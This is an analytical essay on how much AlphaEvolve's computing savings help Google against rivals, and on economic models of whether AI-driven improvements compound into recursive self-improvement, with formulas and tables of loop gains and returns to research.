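Google has unusual control over its computing stack. It can change the chip's circuits, the XLA compiler, the kernels and the scheduler, and test how a change in one affects the others. A lab that uses Nvidia GPUs can write new kernels but must wait for Nvidia to change the chip or its closed libraries. Nvidia has similar control over its own chips and software, as does Meta over its MTIA chips. It is hard to tell from the gains Google has published so far how much this control helps. The Borg scheduling rule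 and the kernel tiling rule needed no new chip or compiler, and Google has not disclosed the savings from the new TPU circuit.

Companies also need engineers who can check what a search produces. Anthropic found that human code review became a bottleneck once Claude was writing most of its code. It now has Claude review every change as well, and estimates that these reviews would have caught only about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on its website. JetBrains engineering director Dmitrii Batkovich says people there still decide on the benchmark, the review and the release. A rival with strong models but few kernel experts would therefore find candidates faster than it could safely deploy them.

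Google rents TPUs to competing AI developers, so they benefit without any effort when Google improves the chip or the compiler. But they benefit from Borg's scheduling rule only if Google passes on the savings.

### Gains tuned to one company's machines

A rule that saves compute at Google may do nothing elsewhere. Consider a rival whose cluster consists of identical machines, where every training job takes up whole machines. On each free machine, the job needs all the processor time and all the memory, so $c = m = 1$ and Borg's new rule gives

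$$\text{score} = -(1 + 1 + 1 + 1) = -4.$$

The rule gives every free machine in such a cluster the same score, so it can't help choose between them. The choice depends on which machines have fast connections to each other and which might fail, and the formula includes neither factor. It doesn't count AI chips either. The rule could help the same company with its ordinary servers, where many small jobs with different resource needs share each machine.

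Google's own experiments show that rules tuned for one workload can work poorly on another. Mockingjay, the best cache rule on standard benchmarks, could do worse than the textbook rule on Google's workloads, and the code-layout rule that sped up Clang did nothing for Google Search until engineers retuned it. A rule tuned at one company may well lose its benefit at another.

Kernels depend even more on the hardware. On a TPU v6e, the tiling rule has 128 MiB of fast memory available. Nvidia's GPUs have tens of megabytes of shared cache and divide the work among many small processors, so the same tile sizes would suit them poorly. Meta's engineers, who work with three families of chips, write that such differences require separate tiling strategies and often a different algorithm, not just translated code. They estimate two to eight weeks of expert time for each kernel on each platform.

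Moving to a newer chip from the same company can cause the same trouble. When Nvidia went from its Ampere chips to Hopper, it added a unit that moves large blocks of data while the processor does other work, and engineers had to restructure kernels to use it. Meta expects a new hardware generation to arrive every 12 to 18 months and make existing optimizations obsolete. Google's tiling rule will probably become obsolete too, so copying it would help a rival little. A working set of evaluators that engineers can use on each new chip is more useful than any single rule.

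General ideas transfer to other companies' data centers better than exact formulas do. Placing a job on a machine whose free resources match the proportions the job needs makes sense in any data center where jobs compete for two resources, even if the best weights differ. A rival could build such an idea into the starting program for its own search.

### The advantage of size

The same percentage saving is worth more to a company with a larger computing bill. In a hypothetical example, a rule that saves 0.7% is worth $70 million a year to a company that spends $10 billion on computing, and $700 million to one that spends $100 billion. Finding the rule costs both companies about the same, because the cost of the search depends on the evaluator and the number of candidates, and hardly on how many machines will use the rule.

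If $C$ is the yearly computing bill, $s$ the fraction saved and $K$ the full cost of the search, including engineers, the search pays for itself within a year if

$$sC > K, \qquad \text{or} \qquad C > \frac{K}{s}.$$

The table assumes that each search costs $5 million and gives the gain in the first year after subtracting that cost.

| Saving found | $10 billion bill | $100 billion bill | Break-even bill |
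|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7% | $65 million | $695 million | $0.7 billion |
| 0.1% | $5 million | $95 million | $5 billion |
| 0.02% | −$3 million | $15 million | $25 billion |

When an improvement is large, the two companies' difference in size hardly affects their competition. After costs, the smaller company cuts its bill by 0.65% and the larger by 0.695%, so their relative costs stay almost the same. The larger company saves more money mainly because its bill is larger.

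Size matters more for small improvements. Suppose searches at 50 places in the software could each save 0.02% of the bill, or 1% in total. Running all 50 would gain the larger company $750 million in the first year, while the smaller one would lose $150 million. The smaller company might break even on some of them over several years, but new chips and changed workloads may eliminate the savings before then. A larger fleet also makes it easier to tell whether a gain of 0.02% is real, since engineers can average over more machines.

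This advantage shrinks as searches get cheaper. If a search costs $100,000 instead of $5 million, a saving of 0.02% covers that cost within a year for any company whose annual bill is above $500 million. Better models and reusable evaluators lower the cost for everyone, but the smaller company benefits most because it can now afford searches that the larger one was already running.

The assumption of equal search costs also doesn't always hold, because a large company usually runs more kinds of chips and programs. If it needs ten searches to cover its fleet and a more uniform rival needs only one, its ten-times-larger bill gives it no advantage in the calculation.

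### More room for improvement

A rival with less optimized software has more to gain from the same method. Suppose Google strands 5% of its capacity and lowers that to 4.3%, while a rival strands 15% and lowers that to 10%. Google's usable capacity rises from 95% to 95.7% of its total, an increase of 0.7%. The rival's rises from 85% to 90%, an increase of 5.9%. Google's lead in usable capacity per machine falls from 12% to 6%.

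The published results fit this pattern. Klarna and Schrödinger sped up their training far more than Google sped up Gemini's, and MaxKernel gained far more on new designs than on an attention kernel already optimized by hand.

Large gains are also easier to confirm. A test as noisy as Google's single-pool scheduling experiment would detect a five-point improvement but not a 0.7-point one. A rival with a lot of waste can therefore start with a cruder simulator than Google's, and will need a better one only as the remaining gains shrink.

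Rivals can do some of that catching up without AI-driven search. Google's engineers had improved on best fit years earlier with a handwritten formula, and a rival still using best fit could start by copying the published ideas. AlphaEvolve and its imitators reduce the number of people a company needs to close the rest of the gap. A young lab that could never have hired enough kernel experts can now tune far more of its code, whereas Google already had those experts and used AlphaEvolve to improve on their work.

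## Models of how far the gains compound

Google can use the computing power that AlphaEvolve saves to train a better Gemini, and a better Gemini may find further savings. If each saving leads to another, a 1% gain could eventually be worth much more than 1%. Some researchers call any such feedback recursive self-improvement, while others use the term only for feedback strong enough to make progress accelerate.

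### The loop from one Gemini to the next

The loop starts with a faster kernel, which shortens training and so gives Google more effective compute (computing power multiplied by how efficiently software uses it). Google can use that compute to train a better Gemini, which should make AlphaEvolve better at searching and may help it find the next saving. The table lists the public evidence for each link.

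| Link | Best public evidence | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| A faster kernel shortens training | Google's reported 1% | how Google measured it |
| Shorter training gives more effective compute | arithmetic: 1% less time allows 1.01% more training | whether Google trains for longer or just stops sooner |
| More effective compute gives a better model | comparisons across many companies' models | figures for Gemini |
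| A better model searches better | one mathematical ablation and a few kernel and compiler tests | a test on Gemini's own training code |
| A better search finds the next saving | none | a second cut in training time, found by a later Gemini |

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) quantifies the link between training compute and capability using the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into one score. Doubling a model's training compute is associated with a rise of about 4.5 points, so 1% more compute adds about 0.065 points. AlphaEvolve's saving of about 1% would therefore add about a fifteenth of the one-point difference between Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Opus 4.8.

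The evidence that better models search better is mixed. Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote much faster kernels than Gemini 3 Flash, but in the compiler project, Gemini 3 Pro beat the standard rule for speed only when it started from Gemini 2.5 Pro's best rule.

In a brief discussion of the feedback at the end of the white paper, Novikov and colleagues call the gains so far "moderate" and write that such gains take months to improve the next AlphaEvolve. They expect more valuable discoveries as people build more evaluators. In the May 2026 review, Novikov and colleagues quote Jeff Dean's description of the new chip circuit as "TPU brains helping design next-generation TPU bodies", but give no figure for how strong the feedback is.

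Google's executives have reportedly gone further since then. According to therandomarchivist's personal newsletter, *2027*, Google co-founder Sergey Brin said in October 2026 that the company was "starting to get onto that RSI [recursive self-improvement] treadmill". Two weeks later, chief executive Sundar Pichai reportedly said that AI was already speeding up Google's training and releases. The newsletter includes no measurements to support either remark.

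### Savings in days of growth

The training compute of notable AI models has grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010, according to an estimate that Cunningham and colleagues cite. If compute grows by a factor $G$ each year, a saving that multiplies effective compute by $k$ is worth

$$\text{days of growth} = 365 \times \frac{\ln k}{\ln G}.$$

With fivefold annual growth, the 1% cut in training time ($k = 1/0.99$) is equivalent to about 2.3 days of growth, and a 0.7% increase in capacity ($k = 1.007$) to about 1.6 days. A rival with the same chips and growth, but without the faster kernel, would reach Google's effective training compute a little over two days later.

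Software progress is also fast compared with a 1% saving. Cunningham and colleagues use an estimate that the compute needed to reach the same training result falls by two-thirds each year. Matching that would take about 109 separate 1% savings a year, or roughly two a week.

The 0.7% saving is a share of the whole fleet's compute and the 1% saving is a share of Gemini's training time, so they can't be added to get 1.7%. If Gemini's training uses 10% of the fleet's compute, the 1% saving equals 0.1% of the fleet's compute, and the two savings together equal 0.8%. Gemini's training gains 1% plus whatever it gets from the recovered capacity, which may be close to nothing because the scheduling rule doesn't account for AI chips.

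### One gain, repeated gains and feedback

A one-time saving of 1% does not compound. Every later model trains slightly faster than it otherwise would, but effective compute grows no faster from one year to the next.

If AlphaEvolve finds another 1% gain in effective compute for each generation of Gemini, and Google keeps all the earlier gains, they compound to $1.01^{10} = 1.105$ after ten generations, an increase of 10.5%. If compute grows fivefold a year, that is equivalent to about 23 days of growth.

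Neither case involves feedback, in which one gain causes another. The loop gain $L$ is the further percentage improvement that a 1% improvement brings about in the next round. A first gain $g$ leads to a second gain of $gL$, a third of $gL^2$, and so on. If $L$ is below 1, the total is

$$g + gL + gL^2 + \dots = \frac{g}{1-L}.$$

The table shows what becomes of a first gain of 1%, counting that gain as the first round.

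| Loop gain $L$ | Total after 5 rounds | Total after 10 rounds | Eventual total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.1% | 1.1% | 1.1% |
| 0.5 | 1.9% | 2.0% | 2% |
| 0.9 | 4.1% | 6.5% | 10% |
| 1.0 | 5.0% | 10.0% | no limit |
| 1.1 | 6.1% | 15.9% | no limit |

The totals for 0.9 and 1.1 are not far apart after five rounds, although only the first series eventually levels off. If each round takes months, it could take years to tell whether a real loop was above or below 1. The formula also assumes that $L$ stays constant, which becomes less plausible the longer the process runs.

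AlphaEvolve's own feedback loop is probably very weak. Suppose it finds a 1% saving in each generation, and a Gemini trained with 1% more effective compute makes the next saving 1% larger, or 1.01%. The feedback contributes only the extra 0.01 percentage points, so $L = 0.01$. Over ten generations, this adds only about 0.1 points. $L$ would reach 1 only if 1% more effective compute doubled the saving that AlphaEvolve finds next.

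A strong feedback loop would therefore have to include most of a lab's research instead of a single tool. Published models cover this larger loop.

### Returns to software research

*Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Eth and Davidson, 2025), a report from the research organization Forethought, considers what would happen if AI did all the research on AI software while the number of chips stayed the same. Better software would let those chips run more AI researchers, or more capable ones, who would improve the software again. But researchers find the easiest improvements first, so each further improvement takes more work.

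The outcome depends on the return to research, $r$, which is the number of times software efficiency doubles when the total research effort to date doubles. If $r$ is above 1, progress keeps accelerating even though research gets harder.

In a simple version of the model, software efficiency is $S = I^r$, where $I$ is the total research effort so far, and the effort added each month is proportional to $S$. Each doubling of efficiency then takes $2^{1/r-1}$ times as long as the one before. The table assumes that the first doubling takes 12 months.

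| Return to research $r$ | 1st doubling | 2nd | 3rd | 4th |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 12 months | 24 | 48 | 96 |
| 1 | 12 months | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| 2 | 12 months | 8.5 | 6 | 4.2 |

Eth and Davidson use past data on how research effort improved AI algorithms to conclude that the feedback from AI improving AI could overcome diminishing returns. Their conclusion applies only once AI has automated AI research. AlphaEvolve is far from that, since people still choose its goals and write its evaluators.

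Eth and Davidson consider two further obstacles: training a model from scratch takes months, and testing new algorithms often requires a lot of computing. They reply that better algorithms have in the past reduced the computing needed for training runs and experiments, so both could speed up too. AlphaEvolve's tiling rule is a small example, because it shortens every training run that relies heavily on the kernel.

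*How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (Davidson and Houlden, 2025) adds two factors to the return to research: how much faster research becomes when AI first takes it over, and how far software still is from its fundamental limits. Forecasts vary widely. Transformer's *When AI starts writing itself* cites an estimate, based on interviews with AI researchers, that progress could become 2 to 20 times as fast. Davidson's estimates allow for a thousandfold increase in capabilities within a year.

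### Research that has to wait for chips

Other researchers doubt that AI researchers could speed up progress this much without more chips. If a lab can run 100 experiments a month, ten times as many AI researchers may choose better experiments, but they can still run only 100. Experiments already use most of the compute at leading labs. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that only 10% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 went to final training runs.

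Nobody knows how well clever planning can replace experiments. Cunningham and colleagues report that two of their co-authors, Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu, tried to estimate this from changes in the relative prices of labor and compute, but the results were inconclusive.

AlphaEvolve's savings ease this shortage. If a faster kernel shortens experiments by 1%, the same chips can run about 1% more of them. The scarcer compute is, the more infrastructure savings are worth and the less a lab gains from additional AI researchers.

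Scale could be another obstacle. Hans Gundlach and colleagues estimated that better algorithms have made pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, 2.5 times as efficient each year for the largest models but only 1.5 times for small ones. In that case, a lab might discover excellent algorithms and still need more compute to benefit from them. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate this with a deliberately extreme formula,

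$$C = \min(A, T) \times T,$$

where $C$ is capability, $A$ the quality of the algorithms and $T$ the training compute. If $A$ and $T$ are both 10, capability is 100. Raising $A$ to 1,000 changes nothing, but doubling $T$ after that raises capability to 400. They also offer a reply. Labs may have found algorithms that suit large models because they kept buying more compute, and might look for different ones if the supply stopped growing.

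This objection largely does not apply to the tiling rule. The rule lets the chips do more operations per second without changing the number that training requires, so it has the same effect as buying more chips and counts as an increase in $T$.

### An estimate of today's loop gain

Cunningham and eight fellow economists also estimate how strong the feedback is today. In simplified notation, their condition for self-sustaining acceleration is

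$$L = r \times p \times 6.5 > 1.$$

As before, $r$ is the return to research. The 6.5 is the number of ECI points a model gains when effective compute rises about 2.7-fold, and $p$ is the proportional increase in research productivity from a model that scores one point higher.

The model uses an $r$ of about 1, because algorithmic efficiency and research inputs have both roughly tripled each year. The loop gain then exceeds 1 if $p$ is above 0.15. Anthropic would meet this condition if switching from Claude Opus 4.7 to Opus 4.8 made its research about 15% more productive.

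The only available estimate of $p$ is rough. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out in February 2025, studies had not shown that AI made engineers more productive. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher, and Anthropic's staff have since reported becoming four times as productive with Claude. A fourfold increase over 16 points is about 9% per point, which gives a loop gain of about 0.56. A permanent 1% increase in effective compute would then eventually become 2.3%, equal to about five days of growth.

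The fourfold figure comes from a survey about a different model, Claude Mythos Preview, so it does not quite match the 16 points. Cunningham and colleagues also think the figure is very likely too high. A separate survey of technical workers found gains of 1.4 to 2 times. The estimate of algorithmic progress is also uncertain, since a 2026 study put it at tenfold a year instead of threefold. The table shows the loop gain recalculated with these alternatives, with the 16 points and the growth in research inputs unchanged.

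| Productivity gain from AI | $L$ if efficiency triples each year | $L$ if it grows tenfold each year |
|---|---|---|
| 1.4 times | 0.14 | 0.29 |
| 2 times | 0.28 | 0.59 |
| 4 times | 0.56 | 1.18 |

The loop gain exceeds 1 only if the two highest estimates are used together. Using both probably overstates the gain, because people's work is only one input to research. If engineers become four times as productive but have to wait for the same chips, research speeds up less than fourfold. Anthropic reports that its typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. But even if research itself had become eight times as productive over those 16 points, the loop gain with threefold progress would be 0.84.

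The feedback seems to be getting stronger. The 9% is an average over 16 points, and the latest points probably add more than the early ones did, because models can now carry out much longer tasks. Cunningham and colleagues cite a comparison of research decisions in which Claude Mythos Preview beat human researchers 64% of the time, up from 50% for Claude models released in 2025. The loop gain could therefore cross 1 soon, even if it has averaged well below 1 since early 2025.

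Two of the economists wrote a note about an earlier version of the paper for their employer, the AI-evaluation organization METR (2026). They describe the calibration as "very loose and meant to be a first draft". The most uncertain part is how much a more capable model speeds up algorithmic progress, which is also the least-tested part of AlphaEvolve's loop. They conclude that nobody can rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

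### Naam's lower estimate

In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, Naam finds a weaker loop. He calculates that the feedback would have to be 5 to 10 times as strong to sustain itself, which puts the loop gain between 0.1 and 0.2. At that strength, an initial 1% gain would grow to a total of 1.1% to 1.25%. He adds that he could be wrong, since forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI progress.

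The Noahpinion article *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* summarizes Naam's reasoning. OpenAI's data show that AI can automate only short pieces of research. Because of diminishing returns, each increase in capability should speed up research by less, and faster progress will require exponentially more money and compute. Naam also saw no sign that AI progress was accelerating.

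Later evidence from METR challenges his last point. According to Noahpinion, METR studied Anthropic's internal records and found that progress had sped up in late 2025, but not because training compute was growing faster. METR guesses that AI caused perhaps 80% of the acceleration. The study relies on Anthropic's own capability index and on unpublished data, so outsiders cannot check it.

Faster progress alone would not settle the dispute. Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, shows that more chips, money or researchers can speed up progress without making the feedback self-sustaining. In his basic model, self-sustaining feedback depends on a reproduction number,

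$$R = \frac{\chi a}{\sigma}.$$

Here $a$ is how much a better model could raise later research productivity, $\chi$ is the share of that benefit that survives testing and deployment, and $\sigma$ is how quickly research gets harder. If $R$ is above 1, small gains grow from one development cycle to the next. AlphaEvolve's first TPU circuit is an example of low $\chi$ because standard design tools also found the same improvement.

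The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel expects a sudden change. Noahpinion quotes him as arguing that AI research resembles mathematics, where models went from failing at simple addition to solving a famous open problem in about three years. The comparison suits AlphaEvolve's tasks because, as in mathematics, a computer can check the answers easily. It is less convincing for research that requires a long training run to test each idea.

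### How long infrastructure can supply new gains

Infrastructure has less room for improvement than many other kinds of software. Cunningham and colleagues point out that a kernel running at 50% of a chip's peak speed can at most double its speed. Even if Google doubled the speed of every kernel and training ran twice as fast, the gain would equal 157 days of compute growth, and Google could get it only once.

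The loop can weaken well before a program reaches its limit. In Burtsev's example, the difficulty of research rises as $\sigma = 2/(1-x)$, where $x$ is the share of the possible improvement already achieved. If the feedback $\chi a$ stays at 3, $R$ starts at 1.5, falls to 1 when a third of the possible improvement has been achieved, and reaches 0.75 at the halfway point. A loop can thus run fast for a while and then slow down, which Cunningham and colleagues call a "growth spurt".

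AlphaEvolve could avoid the limit on chip speed by reducing the number of operations that training requires. The May 2026 review lists neural network building blocks and synthetic data among the things AlphaEvolve has improved, but gives no figures for them. Such changes may be able to improve Gemini much more than kernel tuning can. They are also harder to search for, because testing a new model design may require an expensive training run. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help most where checking takes few resources, as in making finished models run faster.

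Each new chip creates another chance to find faster kernels, but it also makes old gains obsolete. If each chip makes the previous tiling rule useless and AlphaEvolve finds another 1%, Google stays 1% ahead of where its experts would have been and never reaches the 10.5% that ten lasting gains would bring. If half of the earlier gains survive each change of chip, the total approaches 2%. A loop gain of 0.5 would give the same total, even though no gain causes another in this case. A steady stream of improvements from AlphaEvolve therefore doesn't prove that there is feedback.

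Frequent hardware changes make fast tuning more valuable. In the earlier example, experts need three months to tune for a new chip and AlphaEvolve needs a week. If Google uses the chip for 18 months, and training runs 10% slower until the kernels are tuned, Google loses 1.7% of the training it could have done if tuning takes three months, and about 0.1% if it takes a week. With these made-up numbers, faster tuning saves more than the 1% that the better rule saved.

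Better models can also extend the search to new kinds of code, such as from FunSearch's short functions to MaxKernel's whole kernels. A lab that has used up the easy gains in matrix multiplication can move on to caches or compilers. This can offset diminishing returns for a while, as long as someone can build an evaluator for each new target. *Will artificial intelligence soon escape human control?*, an Economist article reprinted in Hindustan Times, gives negotiating to acquire a collection of undigitized scientific papers as an example of work that AI may take longer to automate.

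AlphaEvolve's gains can also compound by freeing engineers from tuning. Novikov and colleagues write that kernel engineers can now spend more time on "strategic, higher-level optimization problems". Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that researchers' salaries make up about a third of the cost of developing a model. If labs divide their budgets sensibly, 3% more researchers would add about 1% to total research effort, which with $r = 1$ would eventually make the algorithms about 1% more efficient. For a lab with 1,000 researchers, freeing 30 of them would be worth as much as the cut in Gemini's training time. Google hasn't published how much staff time AlphaEvolve saves in total.

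How fast gains compound also depends on the length of the development cycle, because however much research a lab does, a gain can contribute to further gains only once the lab builds the next model or chip. In Burtsev's model, the effect of a gain grows by at most a factor of $R$ per cycle. If $R$ is 1.5 and a cycle takes six months, the effect can grow 2.25-fold in a year. If the cycle takes three years, which is plausible for a new chip, the effect can grow by only about 14% a year. Better kernels can therefore feed back much faster than better circuits, even if the circuits eventually save more.

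Rivals can strengthen the loop by building on one another's work. Suppose two labs each have a reproduction number of 0.6 on their own, and each also gets half of the other's gains, adjusted for how hard its own research has become. Together they reach 0.6 + 0.5 = 1.1, so the field can sustain acceleration even though neither lab could alone. For infrastructure, the transfer is probably much weaker, because evaluators and tuned rules rarely work on another company's machines.
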